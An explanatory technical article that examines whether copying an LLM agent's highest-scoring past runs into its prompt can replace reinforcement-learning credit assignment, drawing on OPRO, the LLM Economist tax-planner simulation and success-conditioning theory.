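# Replaying an AI agent's best past runs in its prompt as a substitute for credit assignment

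## Credit assignment, replay and learning from a prompt

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading a web page, clicking a link or running a command, and using each result to choose the next action. Ordinary software, called the harness, writes each prompt, passes the chosen action to a browser or other tool and brings back the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus the harness. Developers can therefore improve an agent by training the model further, which changes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), or by leaving the weights alone and changing what the harness puts in the prompt.

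One way to change the prompt is to save the agent's highest-scoring past attempts in a store, called a best-run buffer, and copy them into later prompts. One such system's designers say that it supplies credit assignment, which means working out which of many actions earned a delayed reward. This problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and reward, and is much older than language models.

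### One reward for forty steps

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular pair of running shoes from an online shop, in the right size and under a price limit. It takes 40 steps, and its only score comes at the end, when a checker gives the order a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong.

A run is the full sequence of situations, actions and results in one attempt (most papers call it a "trajectory"). The return is the total reward that a run collects, or the reward collected from a given step onward. When the only reward comes at the end, the two are equal, so every step of a successful shoe purchase has a return of 1. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is the language model plus its prompt, so changing either one changes the policy.

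A return is a fact about one attempt, and one attempt can be lucky. To judge an action, reinforcement learning uses averages. V(s) is the average return from situation s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent faces 300 search results at step 12 and gets the right shoes in 30% of attempts from there, so V is 0.3. If setting the size filter raises that to 60%, the filter has an advantage of +0.3. Opening a page about the shop's history and then coming back leaves the agent where it was, so the advantage is about zero. Ordering the first pair on the list might work 5% of the time, for an advantage of −0.25. Credit assignment means estimating numbers like these from runs that are scored only at the end, as 1 or 0.

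The crudest estimate credits every step with the result of the whole run. When the purchase succeeds, the size filter and the history page therefore get the same credit. This error averages out over enough runs, because the agent visits the history page about as often in failures as in successes. But that can require a great many runs, and each one takes 40 calls to the model.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that agents still took useless steps after training in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Agents trained with equal credit for every action in a run settled at about 7.8 steps per task. The researchers then had the model judge how likely each action looked given the successful outcome, and gave more credit to the likely ones. Runs shortened to about 5.8 steps, and the success rate of a model with 7 billion weights rose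 from 66.1% to 73.8%. Some of the extra length is probably not a credit error. If the reward ignores length, a harmless detour has an advantage near zero, so training does little to remove it.

Longer runs make all of this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical runs at 5 to 20 turns (steps, in the sense used here) in WebShop, 10 to 30 in the web-navigation benchmark WebArena, and 20 to more than 100 in the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. Most of those steps are routine, but a few decide the outcome, and often nobody can tell which until the run is over. A single reward spread over 100 decisions still carries only one number's worth of information. Zhang warns against any fixed formula for how fast the noise grows, since that depends on the task and the policy. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) mapped 1,547 papers on long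 tasks in *The Horizon Gap* and found that testing has the same weakness as training, because a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the task gets longer.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with uniform credit on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. Long tasks may simply be harder, so this gap alone is weak evidence that uniform credit does harm. Stronger evidence is that, at the peak, over 40% of actions taken in identical situations received positive credit in one run and negative credit in another, depending on what the agent did afterwards. Between 39% and 47% of runs completed part of the task but failed overall, and these scored zero, the same as runs that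 made no progress.

When Wang and colleagues split each run at milestones, such as picking up the right object, and compared the run only with others that had reached the same milestone, success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%. The milestone detector supplies information that the final reward lacks, so better credit assignment cannot explain all of the gain.

### The explicit remedy

The textbook remedy is to estimate V directly. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for training language models on rewards, a second network called the critic learns to predict the return from each situation. The training program compares the prediction before an action with what follows it:

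δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

Here r is any reward at this step, and γ is a discount, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If setting the size filter raises the critic's prediction from 0.3 to 0.6, that action immediately gets a credit of about +0.3, 28 steps before the checker examines the order. The program combines these differences over several steps into an estimated advantage for each action. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, collects new runs and repeats the process.

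The critic is the weak part for a language model, because it has to reduce thousands of words to one reliable number. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the uniform-credit method in the two experiments above, has no critic. It samples several runs of the same task and subtracts the group's average return from each run's own. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every action in those two gets +0.75 and every action in the other six gets −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the returns.) Zhang counts 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026, most of which try to give more precise credit than this. Some restart a run from the middle several times and average the outcomes, which is difficult on a live website that has changed since. Others train a critic on whole turns, or ask a language model to grade each step afterwards, though such a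 grade is a judgment that no experiment has tested. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) still describes a reward only at the end as the typical case for long tasks.

Explicit credit assignment can still be inaccurate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PPO with its critic solved 47.4% of the long household tasks with the small model, while GRPO solved 53.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did better, solving 68.8% to GRPO's 64.7%. Any substitute for credit assignment competes with imperfect estimates like these, because nobody training a real agent knows the true advantages.

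### Replay and self-imitation

Runs are expensive, so it is wasteful to learn from each one only once. Experience replay stores past steps and reuses them for later weight updates. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) traces the method to work by Lin in 1992. Only the training program reads the store. In episodic control, an idea from 2008, the agent itself looks up the current situation in its memory and repeats whatever action gave the best outcome there before. Of the older methods, this is the most similar to a best-run buffer. Oh and colleagues call it an extreme way of using past experience, slow because the agent has to search its memory at every step, and liable to generalize poorly.

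Their own method, self-imitation learning, puts the good past back into the weights. The store holds triples of situation, action and return. For each triple the training program minimizes

−log π(a | s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the action and R is the return that followed it. When the return beat the critic's prediction, the action becomes likelier, in proportion to the surprise. When it did not, the second factor is zero and the triple has no effect.

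In a successful run of the shoe purchase, an action at step 12, where V was 0.3, gets a weight of 0.7, while an action at the checkout, where success was already 98% likely, gets 0.02. The critic helps by focusing learning on the parts of the run where success was still in doubt. But it does not separate the size filter from the history page, since both would get 0.7 if the agent took them in the same situation during successful runs. The program still needs to average over many runs to tell them apart.

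Self-imitation helped most where rewards were rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must pick up a key before opening a door. The ordinary agent occasionally picked up the key but didn't learn to do so consistently, while the self-imitating agent picked it up again soon after its first success and went on to find the door. Across 49 Atari games, the method beat its baseline on 35 and raised the median score from 96.1% to 138.7%, on a scale where a human player scores 100%.

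Self-imitation failed in some games. In Venture, the agent never scored during training, so it had nothing to imitate. In James Bond and Star Gunner, it learned quickly but then settled on a mediocre strategy. Oh and colleagues also built a small grid world with a key, a door and a treasure, and placed two apples worth a little reward near the start. Many agents learned to eat the apples and nothing more. Only the version that combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting rarely visited places consistently found the full solution.

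Imitating a run with a good return is justified when the same actions always lead to the same results, because the best possible policy must then do at least as well from the same situation. This reasoning can fail in a shop where stock and prices change, because a good run there may have been luck.

Researchers have since applied self-imitation to language-model agents. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports that it helps on long tasks but makes the policy less varied, so the agent keeps trying much the same thing. To counter this, the paper adds a reward that encourages exploration, on a schedule that changes during training. Like experience replay, this method still works by changing the model's weights.

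### Improvement with a frozen model

A frozen model's weights do not change while the agent works, but its behaviour still can. A language model computes the probability of each next word from everything in its prompt, so examples placed there shift what it does next. In this process, called in-context learning, a model shown three dates rewritten in a certain format will usually rewrite a fourth the same way. In the notation above, adding text E to the prompt changes the policy from π(a | s) to π(a | s, E), and removing E restores the original policy.

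The first reason developers give for learning from a prompt is cost. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) had a frozen model attempt 100 mathematics problems in groups, compare its better and worse answers, and write short lessons that were added to later prompts. This cost about $18, while training the weights of the comparison systems cost $10,000 or more. The frozen model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 67.9% to 73.3%, while the best of the weight-trained systems scored 59.8%.

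Those systems used much smaller models, however, which accounts for most of the difference. On the 2024 competition, the same prompt method raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights from 29.1% to 33.5%, while weight training raised the score of another model of that size from 29.6% to 67.0%. The prompt method offers a cheap, modest gain on a model too large for most people to train. The Youtu-Agent Team add that training data is scarce in specialized fields and that a model trained for one field often does worse in others.

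Developers often cannot change a model's weights, because many of the strongest models are available only as a service that takes text in and sends text out. A few providers have let customers train a model they cannot download. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which a grading program scores each answer and training makes high-scoring answers likelier. But OpenAI is winding down this option. It stopped accepting training jobs from organizations new to the platform on 7 May 2026, tightened the rules again on 2 July, and lists 6 January 2027 as the next date in the wind-down. Developers can use a store of past experience without permission to train the model. *ExpHarness* (2026), a system that selects experience for a frozen model to read, works with closed models through their ordinary inputs and outputs, though the same paper notes that instructions in a prompt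 do not reliably carry over into behaviour.

Long tasks can also make reinforcement learning on complete runs infeasible. *KLong* (2026) reports that some take more than 12 hours each. A record copied into the prompt, by contrast, can affect the very next call. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that retraining may also make the model lose abilities it had before. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and keeps past runs in a memory. When the agent has to choose an action, the program retrieves the relevant runs and uses them to estimate the advantage of each option. This costs less than a thirtieth as much as the weight training they compare it with.

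A best-run buffer is simpler because it has no critic and computes no advantages. The harness selects the highest-scoring runs and puts their records in a frozen model's prompt. Those records include any visit to the history page alongside the use of the size filter. Any separation of useful steps from idle ones must therefore come from the choice of runs or from how the model reads them.

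## How a best-run buffer works: the simulated tax planner

A best-run buffer needs very little machinery. The harness repeats six steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains the task, the current situation and the records now in the buffer.
2. Send the prompt to the model, which chooses an action.
3. Carry out the action and compute a score from the result.
4. Combine the situation, the action and the score into a triple, and add it to the buffer.
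5. If the buffer now holds more than h triples, delete the one with the lowest score.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated buffer.

If B is the buffer and (s, a, R) is the new triple, steps 4 and 5 amount to

B ← the h highest-scoring members of B ∪ {(s, a, R)}

The model is frozen, so any lasting improvement has to come through B. A best-run buffer keeps a record, however old, as long as fewer than h others score higher, whereas an ordinary history would keep the latest records regardless of score.

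The designer decides how much of a task each record covers. A record can hold a single action and the reward that followed, or all 40 steps of the shoe purchase and the final reward of 1 or 0. The more actions a record contains, the more credit assignment the model still has to do when reading it.

### A forerunner that searched for instructions

The same loop had already worked on a problem with no sequence of actions. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to find the instruction that best helps a language model solve school mathematics problems. They call the method OPRO, short for "optimization by prompting". In each round, one model reads the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, ordered from worst to best. An instruction's score is the percentage of about 260 practice problems that a second model solves with it. The first model then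 writes eight new instructions, the harness scores them, and the 20 best overall go into the next prompt.

One search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. By the sixth round it had produced "Let's do the math!", at 78.2%, and in round 107 it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", at 80.2%. After the search found a much better instruction, it usually took several more rounds before all eight new instructions improved. Yang and colleagues attribute this delay to the list, which must contain mostly good instructions before the whole batch gets better. The model first writes variants of the new best instruction, and these gradually push the weaker ones out.

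They also tried the search without its history. The model wrote 50 instructions at once, given only a few sample problems and the starting instruction with its score. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4% in this test. The search with a history reached 78.2% after about the same number of attempts. The gap was smaller on a second task, on sports knowledge, with 84% without the history and 88% with it.

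Results got worse when the researchers hid the scores in the list, put the best instruction first, or shuffled the order. The order may matter because text near the end of a prompt influences a model most. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At low temperatures the model often repeated one instruction for tens of rounds, and at high temperatures it more often ignored the list.

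OPRO stores whole instructions and never has to work out which part of one produced its score. This is the right approach because an instruction succeeds or fails as a whole. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%.

The loop worked poorly on larger problems. When Yang and colleagues used it to look for the shortest route through a set of cities, all three models they tried found the shortest route in every 10-city problem but in none of the 50-city problems. On average, GPT-4's 50-city routes were 11% longer than the shortest route, slightly worse than those from a simple hand-written rule, and the weakest model's were more than three times as long as the shortest.

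### A hundred workers and one planner

The claim about credit assignment comes from *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), which simulates an economy where one language model, the planner, sets income tax rates for up to 100 workers, each also a language model. Every worker has a fixed skill level, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Income is skill times hours. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. High rates redistribute more money but discourage work, so the planner has to balance the two.

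A worker's utility, the number it tries to maximize, rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked. In one version of the simulation, the workers also have personas. One is an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty. A worker loses utility when the model, answering in that persona, judges its taxes unsatisfactory. The planner's score is social welfare:

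SWF = Σ uᵢ / zᵢ

where uᵢ is the utility of worker i and zᵢ is that worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight.

Workers choose their hours at every step of the simulation. The planner acts only once per "tax year", which normally lasts 128 steps, and can raise or lower each rate by at most 20 percentage points. In a standard simulation of 3,000 steps, it makes about 23 decisions.

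An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), used explicit credit assignment on the same kind of problem. It trained neural networks to play the planner and the workers, and each network also learned a value function, like the critic in PPO. The training compared billions of economic designs. Karten and colleagues skip this training, and their planner learns only from its prompt.

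Part of that prompt comes from the buffer, which keeps the h triples of state, action and welfare with the best running averages. The harness copies these into later prompts, "supplying token-level credit assignment across long horizons". (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

The example prompt that Karten and colleagues print is much simpler than this description suggests. For a version with two tax brackets, it contains the best rates so far, "TAX=[60% 60%]", their welfare score, "SWF=1.0", and an instruction to try other rates before settling on the best. It doesn't describe the economy at the time or include a second-best schedule. Elsewhere the paper mentions "the best h trajectories to date", but its list of what the planner's prompt stores includes only one set of rates, the best. The planner also gets recent welfare values and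 charts of how income and utility are distributed among the workers.

Samuel Kleiner, a co-author, wrote an undergraduate thesis on the same project. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025) describes the planner's history as its previous actions and their outcomes, which are the workers' combined incomes and utilities, along with total welfare. In both accounts, a record pairs a set of tax rates with the welfare that followed.

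### Three rounds with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows what the planner can learn from such records. The economy has two tax brackets, and the buffer holds two records (h = 2).

| Tax year | Planner's change | Rates | Average welfare | Buffer at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 20%, 20% | 0.50 | (20%, 20%) → 0.50 |
| 2 | +20, 0 | 40%, 20% | 0.62 | (40%, 20%) → 0.62; (20%, 20%) → 0.50 |
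| 3 | 0, +20 | 40%, 40% | 0.55 | (40%, 20%) → 0.62; (40%, 40%) → 0.55 |

In the first year, the workers adjust their hours to a flat 20% tax, and the harness stores the average welfare. In the second, the planner raises the lower bracket's rate, and welfare improves. In the third, the planner raises the upper bracket's rate as well. Welfare falls but stays above its first-year level, so the harness deletes the first year's record.

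The prompt for the fourth year therefore contains two records that differ only in the upper rate. The model can compare them, infer that raising this rate reduced the score by 0.07, and lower the rate again, which is a simple form of credit assignment. Both records have the lower rate at 40%, so the model can copy that number, but the buffer no longer contains evidence that raising it from 20% helped.

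A best-run buffer tends to lose this kind of evidence, because a comparison needs a worse record as well as a better one. If the prompt contains only the best schedule, as in the printed example, the buffer has no other schedule for the model to compare it with.

### How well the planner did

For most of the experiments, Karten and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They measured its results as a share of the highest achievable welfare, and found that the length of the tax year made a large difference. Dividing the total number of steps by the length of the year also gives the approximate number of decisions the planner made:

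| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Planner decisions (approx.) | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

The planner likely did far better with 256-step years than with 8-step years because longer years gave it more accurate scores. After a tax change, the workers took about 120 steps to finish adjusting their hours. An 8-step year ends when they have barely begun, so its score partly reflects their response to earlier rates. More decisions do not explain the improvement, since the planner made only about 23 decisions with 256-step years, compared with 39 with 8-step years.

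A second experiment varied the prompt. The planner reached 84.9% of the optimum when the prompt included one sentence encouraging it to explore and another encouraging it to settle on a good schedule. It reached 77.9% without the exploration sentence and 63.0% without the sentence about settling. The experiment probably used 64-step years, since the 84.9% matches the result for that setting.

The choice of model also mattered. In simulations of 5,000 steps, Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.0% of the maximum, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.84%, and its GPT-4o reached 98.20%. All three models are now old. The paper gives no error ranges, so the small difference between the two OpenAI models means little, but their larger lead over Llama suggests that some models use the same prompt much better than others.

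These percentages are only as accurate as the estimate of the optimum. Kleiner computed the optimum for small economies by trying every combination of tax rates and working hours in steps of ten. With two workers and two brackets, there are 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations. The best solution was a 100% rate in the lower bracket and 0% in the upper one, with both workers working 60 hours. When Llama played all three roles, it came close, although the workers often chose 65 hours. With 100 workers and three brackets, there would be 11¹⁰³ combinations, so nobody can check the answer this way.

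For the full economy, Karten and colleagues therefore used other comparisons. In the version with personas and seven brackets, the planner's tax schedule gave 93% more welfare than actual US federal rates. US rates are a weak baseline, though. As Zheng and colleagues point out about their own comparison with US rates, there is no reason to expect those rates to maximize such a score.

The harder comparison was with a schedule named after the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to taxation. The Saez schedule beat US rates by 114%, about 10% better than the planner's. The researchers found it by trying variations of the planner's own solution on a grid and keeping the best, not by applying the formula. It is therefore not an independent benchmark, but it shows that the planner missed a better schedule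 close to its own.

A simpler version with three brackets and no personas did use the formula, with estimates that again came from small changes to the planner's solution. The Saez schedule did better there too. Kleiner, however, had earlier found that the language model's schedules produced higher welfare than Saez's. But Kleiner's Saez rates used published estimates of how incomes respond to tax in the United States, and simulated workers may respond quite differently.

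### How much of this is credit assignment?

Karten and colleagues report no experiments that remove the buffer. Their experiments vary the length of the year, the wording of the prompt, the model and the number of workers, but the best past records are always available. Kleiner's thesis has a section called "Ablations" (experiments that remove part of a system), but these experiments replace some of the language models with fixed choices and do not change the memory. The thesis mentions tests of different history lengths but does not give their results.

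Karten's public repository, *LLM Economist*, provides scripts for five sets of experiments: rational workers, workers with personas, elections, a comparison of models and a test of larger populations. None of them removes the best records, although a setting for the length of the history would make related tests easy. A direct test would run the same planner three times, with its best records, with the same number of randomly chosen records, and with none. OPRO's comparison with one-shot generation is a version of this test, and the history clearly helped in that case.

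The experiment on prompt wording comes closest to testing the buffer. Removing the sentence about settling lowered performance by 21.9 percentage points, which suggests that the planner benefits a lot from returning to a good schedule once it has found one. To do this, it has to know which past schedule scored best, but a program can find the highest score without a language model and without judging which decision caused what. It would be useful to compare the planner with a program that changes the rates at random for most of the simulation and then switches to the best schedule it has found, but Karten and colleagues do not report this comparison.

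The harness also solves most of the long-horizon problem for the planner by scoring each of its decisions separately. The simulation lasts for thousands of steps, but each score is an average over the steps that follow the decision. By the end of a 128-step year, the workers have adapted and most of the effect of the new rates shows up in that average. Credit assignment in the shoe purchase would be similarly easy if a checker graded the size filter as soon as the agent set it.

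The remaining problem is close to a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. Each play has its own payout, so there is no delayed reward to distribute among earlier choices. For the tax planner, each possible schedule is a machine and each year is a play.

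Setting taxes is harder in the real world than in the simulation. Cesa-Bianchi, Colomboni and Kasy (2023) study a government that repeatedly chooses tax rates and learns from the results in *Adaptive maximization of social welfare*. They distinguish their problem from a bandit problem because the government cannot observe utility and has to infer it from how people respond to the taxes. The simulation removes this difficulty because the software computes every worker's utility and gives the planner the total.

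The comparison with slot machines is inexact because the planner can move each rate by only 20 points a year, so it may need several years to reach a distant schedule, and because the workers remember some of their own past. But little else carries over from one year to the next, since the workers' skills never change and they cannot save. In the economy of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, workers gather materials, trade, build houses and accumulate money over ten tax years, so a tax in the second year can still affect welfare in the ninth. A learned value function can help there by estimating these delayed effects. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that fixed skills and quick responses are strong assumptions, and that relaxing them would require much longer horizons and might make learning from the prompt unstable.

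One kind of credit assignment remains. The planner has to work out which of a schedule's seven rates were responsible for its single score. The buffer contains no "token-level" credit, which would be a separate judgment about each number the planner writes, so the planner has to infer those judgments by comparing schedules, as in the invented example.

The workers get more direct help. In one example prompt, a worker reads that decreasing labour decreased utility, so labour needs to rise above 10 hours. The software has already compared the outcomes and written the conclusion into the prompt, which is a simple form of explicit credit assignment. The worker only has to follow the advice. Some of the simulation's success may come from this help, since the planner's scores are meaningful only if the workers respond sensibly to each tax change.

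### The argument in five premises

The tax planner therefore shows that a frozen model can improve its decisions when the prompt contains scored records of earlier ones. It does not show that such records can replace credit assignment over a long run of actions. Anyone who makes that broader claim seems to need five premises:

1. *Runs with high returns contain better decisions than runs with low returns.* Luck is the obvious threat. In the tax simulation, an average over 128 steps and 100 workers removes most of it, but a single successful shoe purchase has no such average behind it. Keeping the highest scores also favours the luckiest ones. The instructions that OPRO selected often scored 5% to 20% higher on the practice problems than on new ones. Even without luck, the theory of imitating success puts limits on how much an agent can gain this way.

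2. *A model that reads these runs repeats the decisions that mattered.* A tax record contains a single decision, so copying the whole record is enough. With a record of the shoe purchase, the model has to repeat the size filter and skip the history page. This is the premise that does the work of credit assignment, and it depends on whether models actually use the scores or just copy what they read.

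3. *New situations resemble the stored ones.* The simulated workers keep the same skills throughout, so a schedule that worked in the fifth year should still work in the twentieth. An agent that has learned to buy shoes in one shop may next have to book a flight, or return to the same shop after a redesign. The action that earned a high return may then be useless or unavailable.

4. *The loop keeps finding better runs.* A buffer can only rank what the agent has already tried. If the model mostly repeats its best record, nothing better ever enters the buffer, as happened to OPRO at low temperatures. The tax planner also stopped too early, since a search around its final schedule found another 10% of welfare. Seven brackets with rates in steps of ten points allow more than 19 million schedules, and the planner tried a few dozen at most.

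5. *The score measures what people want.* The buffer ranks records by the score alone, so it preserves any action that raises the score, for good reasons or bad. Even the welfare formula has a weakness here. In Kleiner's version, utility is income after tax minus a cost for hours worked. Take two workers with invented incomes. One earns $50,000 and has a utility of 40,000, which adds 0.8 to the score. The other earns only $100 and lives on the tax rebate, with a utility of 10,000, which adds 100. A planner could therefore raise the score enormously by getting a few people to almost stop working, and the buffer would keep the tax schedule that did it.

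## What imitating successful runs achieves in theory

The first premise was that runs with high returns contain better decisions. Theorists have studied an idealized version of this, called success conditioning, in which an agent makes unlimited runs, discards the failures, and from then on acts exactly as it did in the successes. Success conditioning works surprisingly well, given that nobody tells the agent which actions mattered. A best-run buffer differs in keeping only a few runs, chosen for their extreme scores.

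### How a filter assigns credit

Suppose that every run ends in success or failure, and call the starting policy π₀. Success conditioning replaces it with

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success)

which is how often the agent took action a in situation s, counting only the runs that went on to succeed. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, uses Bayes' rule to turn this around, from the probability of the action given success to the probability of success given the action:

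P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The first term on the right is the starting policy, π₀(a | s). If a success has a return of 1 and a failure a return of 0, the average return is just the probability of success, so P(success | s, a) is Q(s, a) and P(success | s) is V(s). Therefore

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), the multiplier equals 1 + A(s, a) / V(s). Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, those with a negative advantage become less likely, and those with zero advantage keep the same probability.

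At step 12 of the shoe purchase, the agent's chance of success (V) is 0.3. Imitating successful runs makes the agent twice as likely to set the size filter, which has a Q of 0.6, and one-sixth as likely to order the first pair on the list, which has a Q of 0.05. Visiting the history page has a Q of 0.3, so its probability doesn't change. Keeping only the successful runs is enough to assign this credit, because helpful actions are more common among them.

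In a smaller example with several rounds, an agent makes four two-way choices, and only the second affects whether it succeeds. The agent starts out equally likely to pick either option in each choice. In the second choice, the better option leads to success 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. After each round, the agent collects new runs with its new policy and filters them again.

| Round | Better option at the second choice | Each option at the other three choices | Success rate |
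|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so they go from 1:1 to 4:1, 16:1 and 64:1. The success rate approaches 80%, the highest possible. An agent that knew the value of Q for both options could switch to the better one immediately, but it would have to estimate those values first.

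### How much one round can gain

Training methods such as PPO keep each update small, because advantages measured under the old policy become unreliable once the policy has changed a lot. A trust region can formalize this by limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of π₀, the policy it produces has the largest total advantage over the situations that π₀ visits.

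The distance in one situation is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σₐ (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

In most trust-region methods, the developer chooses the limit. Here the starting policy and the task set it, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = (variance of Q(s, a) over the actions that π₀ takes) / V(s)²

Action-influence is high when the agent varies its actions in a situation and some of those actions are much likelier to lead to success than others. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action there, or when its choice of action doesn't affect its chance of success.

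Russo's central result is that three quantities are equal in every situation: the action-influence, the distance the policy moves, and the relative improvement from taking one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. In the example with four choices, Q at the second choice is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Its variance is 0.3², or 0.09, and V is 0.5, so the action-influence is 0.09/0.5² = 0.36. The policy moves by 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5, which is also 0.36. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.68, a relative improvement of 36%. At the three irrelevant choices, all three quantities are zero.

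The relative improvement in V is at least I(s) in every situation. Since I(s) is a variance, it cannot be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. This holds even in a random environment. Lucky events are more common in successful runs, and as Russo points out, an agent that imitates the actions in those runs cannot recreate the luck. With unlimited runs this does no harm, because an action becomes more likely only if it raises the average chance of success.

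However, the improvement can be tiny. Russo's example is a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that plays each half the time wins 50% of its games. After one round of success conditioning, it plays the better machine 50.5% of the time and wins 50.005% of its games, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. It would take 110 rounds for the agent to play the better machine 90% of the time.

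Rare actions also become more likely only slowly, because the chi-squared formula divides by π₀(a | s), so raising a small probability adds a lot to the divergence. If the agent in the four-choice example had started by taking the better option only 1% of the time, one round would have raised this to 3.9%, and it would have needed four rounds to pass 50%. Russo compares the chi-squared limit with one based on KL divergence, the usual measure in this field. For an action with a small starting probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit allows an increase to roughly √δ, while a fixed KL limit allows an increase to roughly 1/log(1/δ). If δ is one in 10,000, these are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constants.

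All of this applies to an agent that imitates its successes perfectly. A language model reading records in its prompt will at best come close. Let Δ be how much worse the approximate policy predicts the actions in successful runs than π₊ does, measured by the standard training loss and added up over a run. Russo shows that the two success rates differ by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

where M reflects how far the situations in past successes differ from those that the new policy will meet. M is 1 if the environment responds predictably. In the four-choice example, a first-round gain of 0.18 is then safe as long as Δ stays below about 0.065. The slot machines' gain of 0.00005 is safe only if Δ is below five billionths. The bound describes the worst case, but it suggests that a rough imitation can easily wipe out a small improvement.

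The guarantee also assumes a single task. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied methods that pool runs from several tasks and then reweight the actions by how well they served each one. Pooling can lower performance by more than reweighting raises it. Suppose two tasks need opposite actions on the same page, and the agent chooses correctly 95% of the time in each. Pooling the runs reduces this to 50%. If the right action succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, reweighting raises it only to 80%. In a similar example by Eysenbach and colleagues, the final policies did 13% worse than the initial ones, and they prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse every time.

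### Where repeated rounds lead

Russo left open where repeated success conditioning ends up. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, it converges to the best policy that uses only the actions π₀ already tries. It is limited to those actions because the formula for π₊ multiplies each action's old probability by Q/V in every round, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

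Language models give almost every possible action some small probability, so in theory the restriction excludes very little. In practice, an action with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not come up in a few hundred runs, and the filter can only select from actions that occurred in those runs.

Brun and Sun also give upper limits on the number of rounds. For a single decision, the number needed to get within ε of the best result grows only as log(1/ε), although it becomes very large if the two best actions are nearly equal. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, the limit grows as 1/ε^p, where p depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. If p is 2, for example, halving ε quadruples the limit. Success conditioning may be faster on typical problems, but standard methods that compute Q and then choose the best action need only about log(1/ε) rounds even for these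 longer tasks.

The theorem assumes an exact Q in every round, which in practice would take a large batch of fresh runs each time. A best-run buffer adds one record at a time, and its old records come from earlier prompts and therefore earlier policies.

### When success means an unusually high score

Many tasks have a range of scores instead of a pass or fail, so someone has to decide what counts as success. Russo keeps the guarantee by rescaling all returns to between 0 and 1 and counting each run as a success with a probability equal to its return. A run with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of passing the filter. Maximizing the success rate is then the same as maximizing the average return.

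Developers more often use a threshold and count every run above it as a success. A best-run buffer does this too, and its threshold is the lowest score it currently holds. Russo shows that a threshold changes the gain in a given situation by a factor of

√(I with the threshold / I with faithful labels) × correlation

The square root is larger than 1 when the threshold separates actions more sharply than the faithful labels do. The correlation between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success falls when the threshold favours actions that are worse on average. A threshold can therefore speed up improvement or reverse it.

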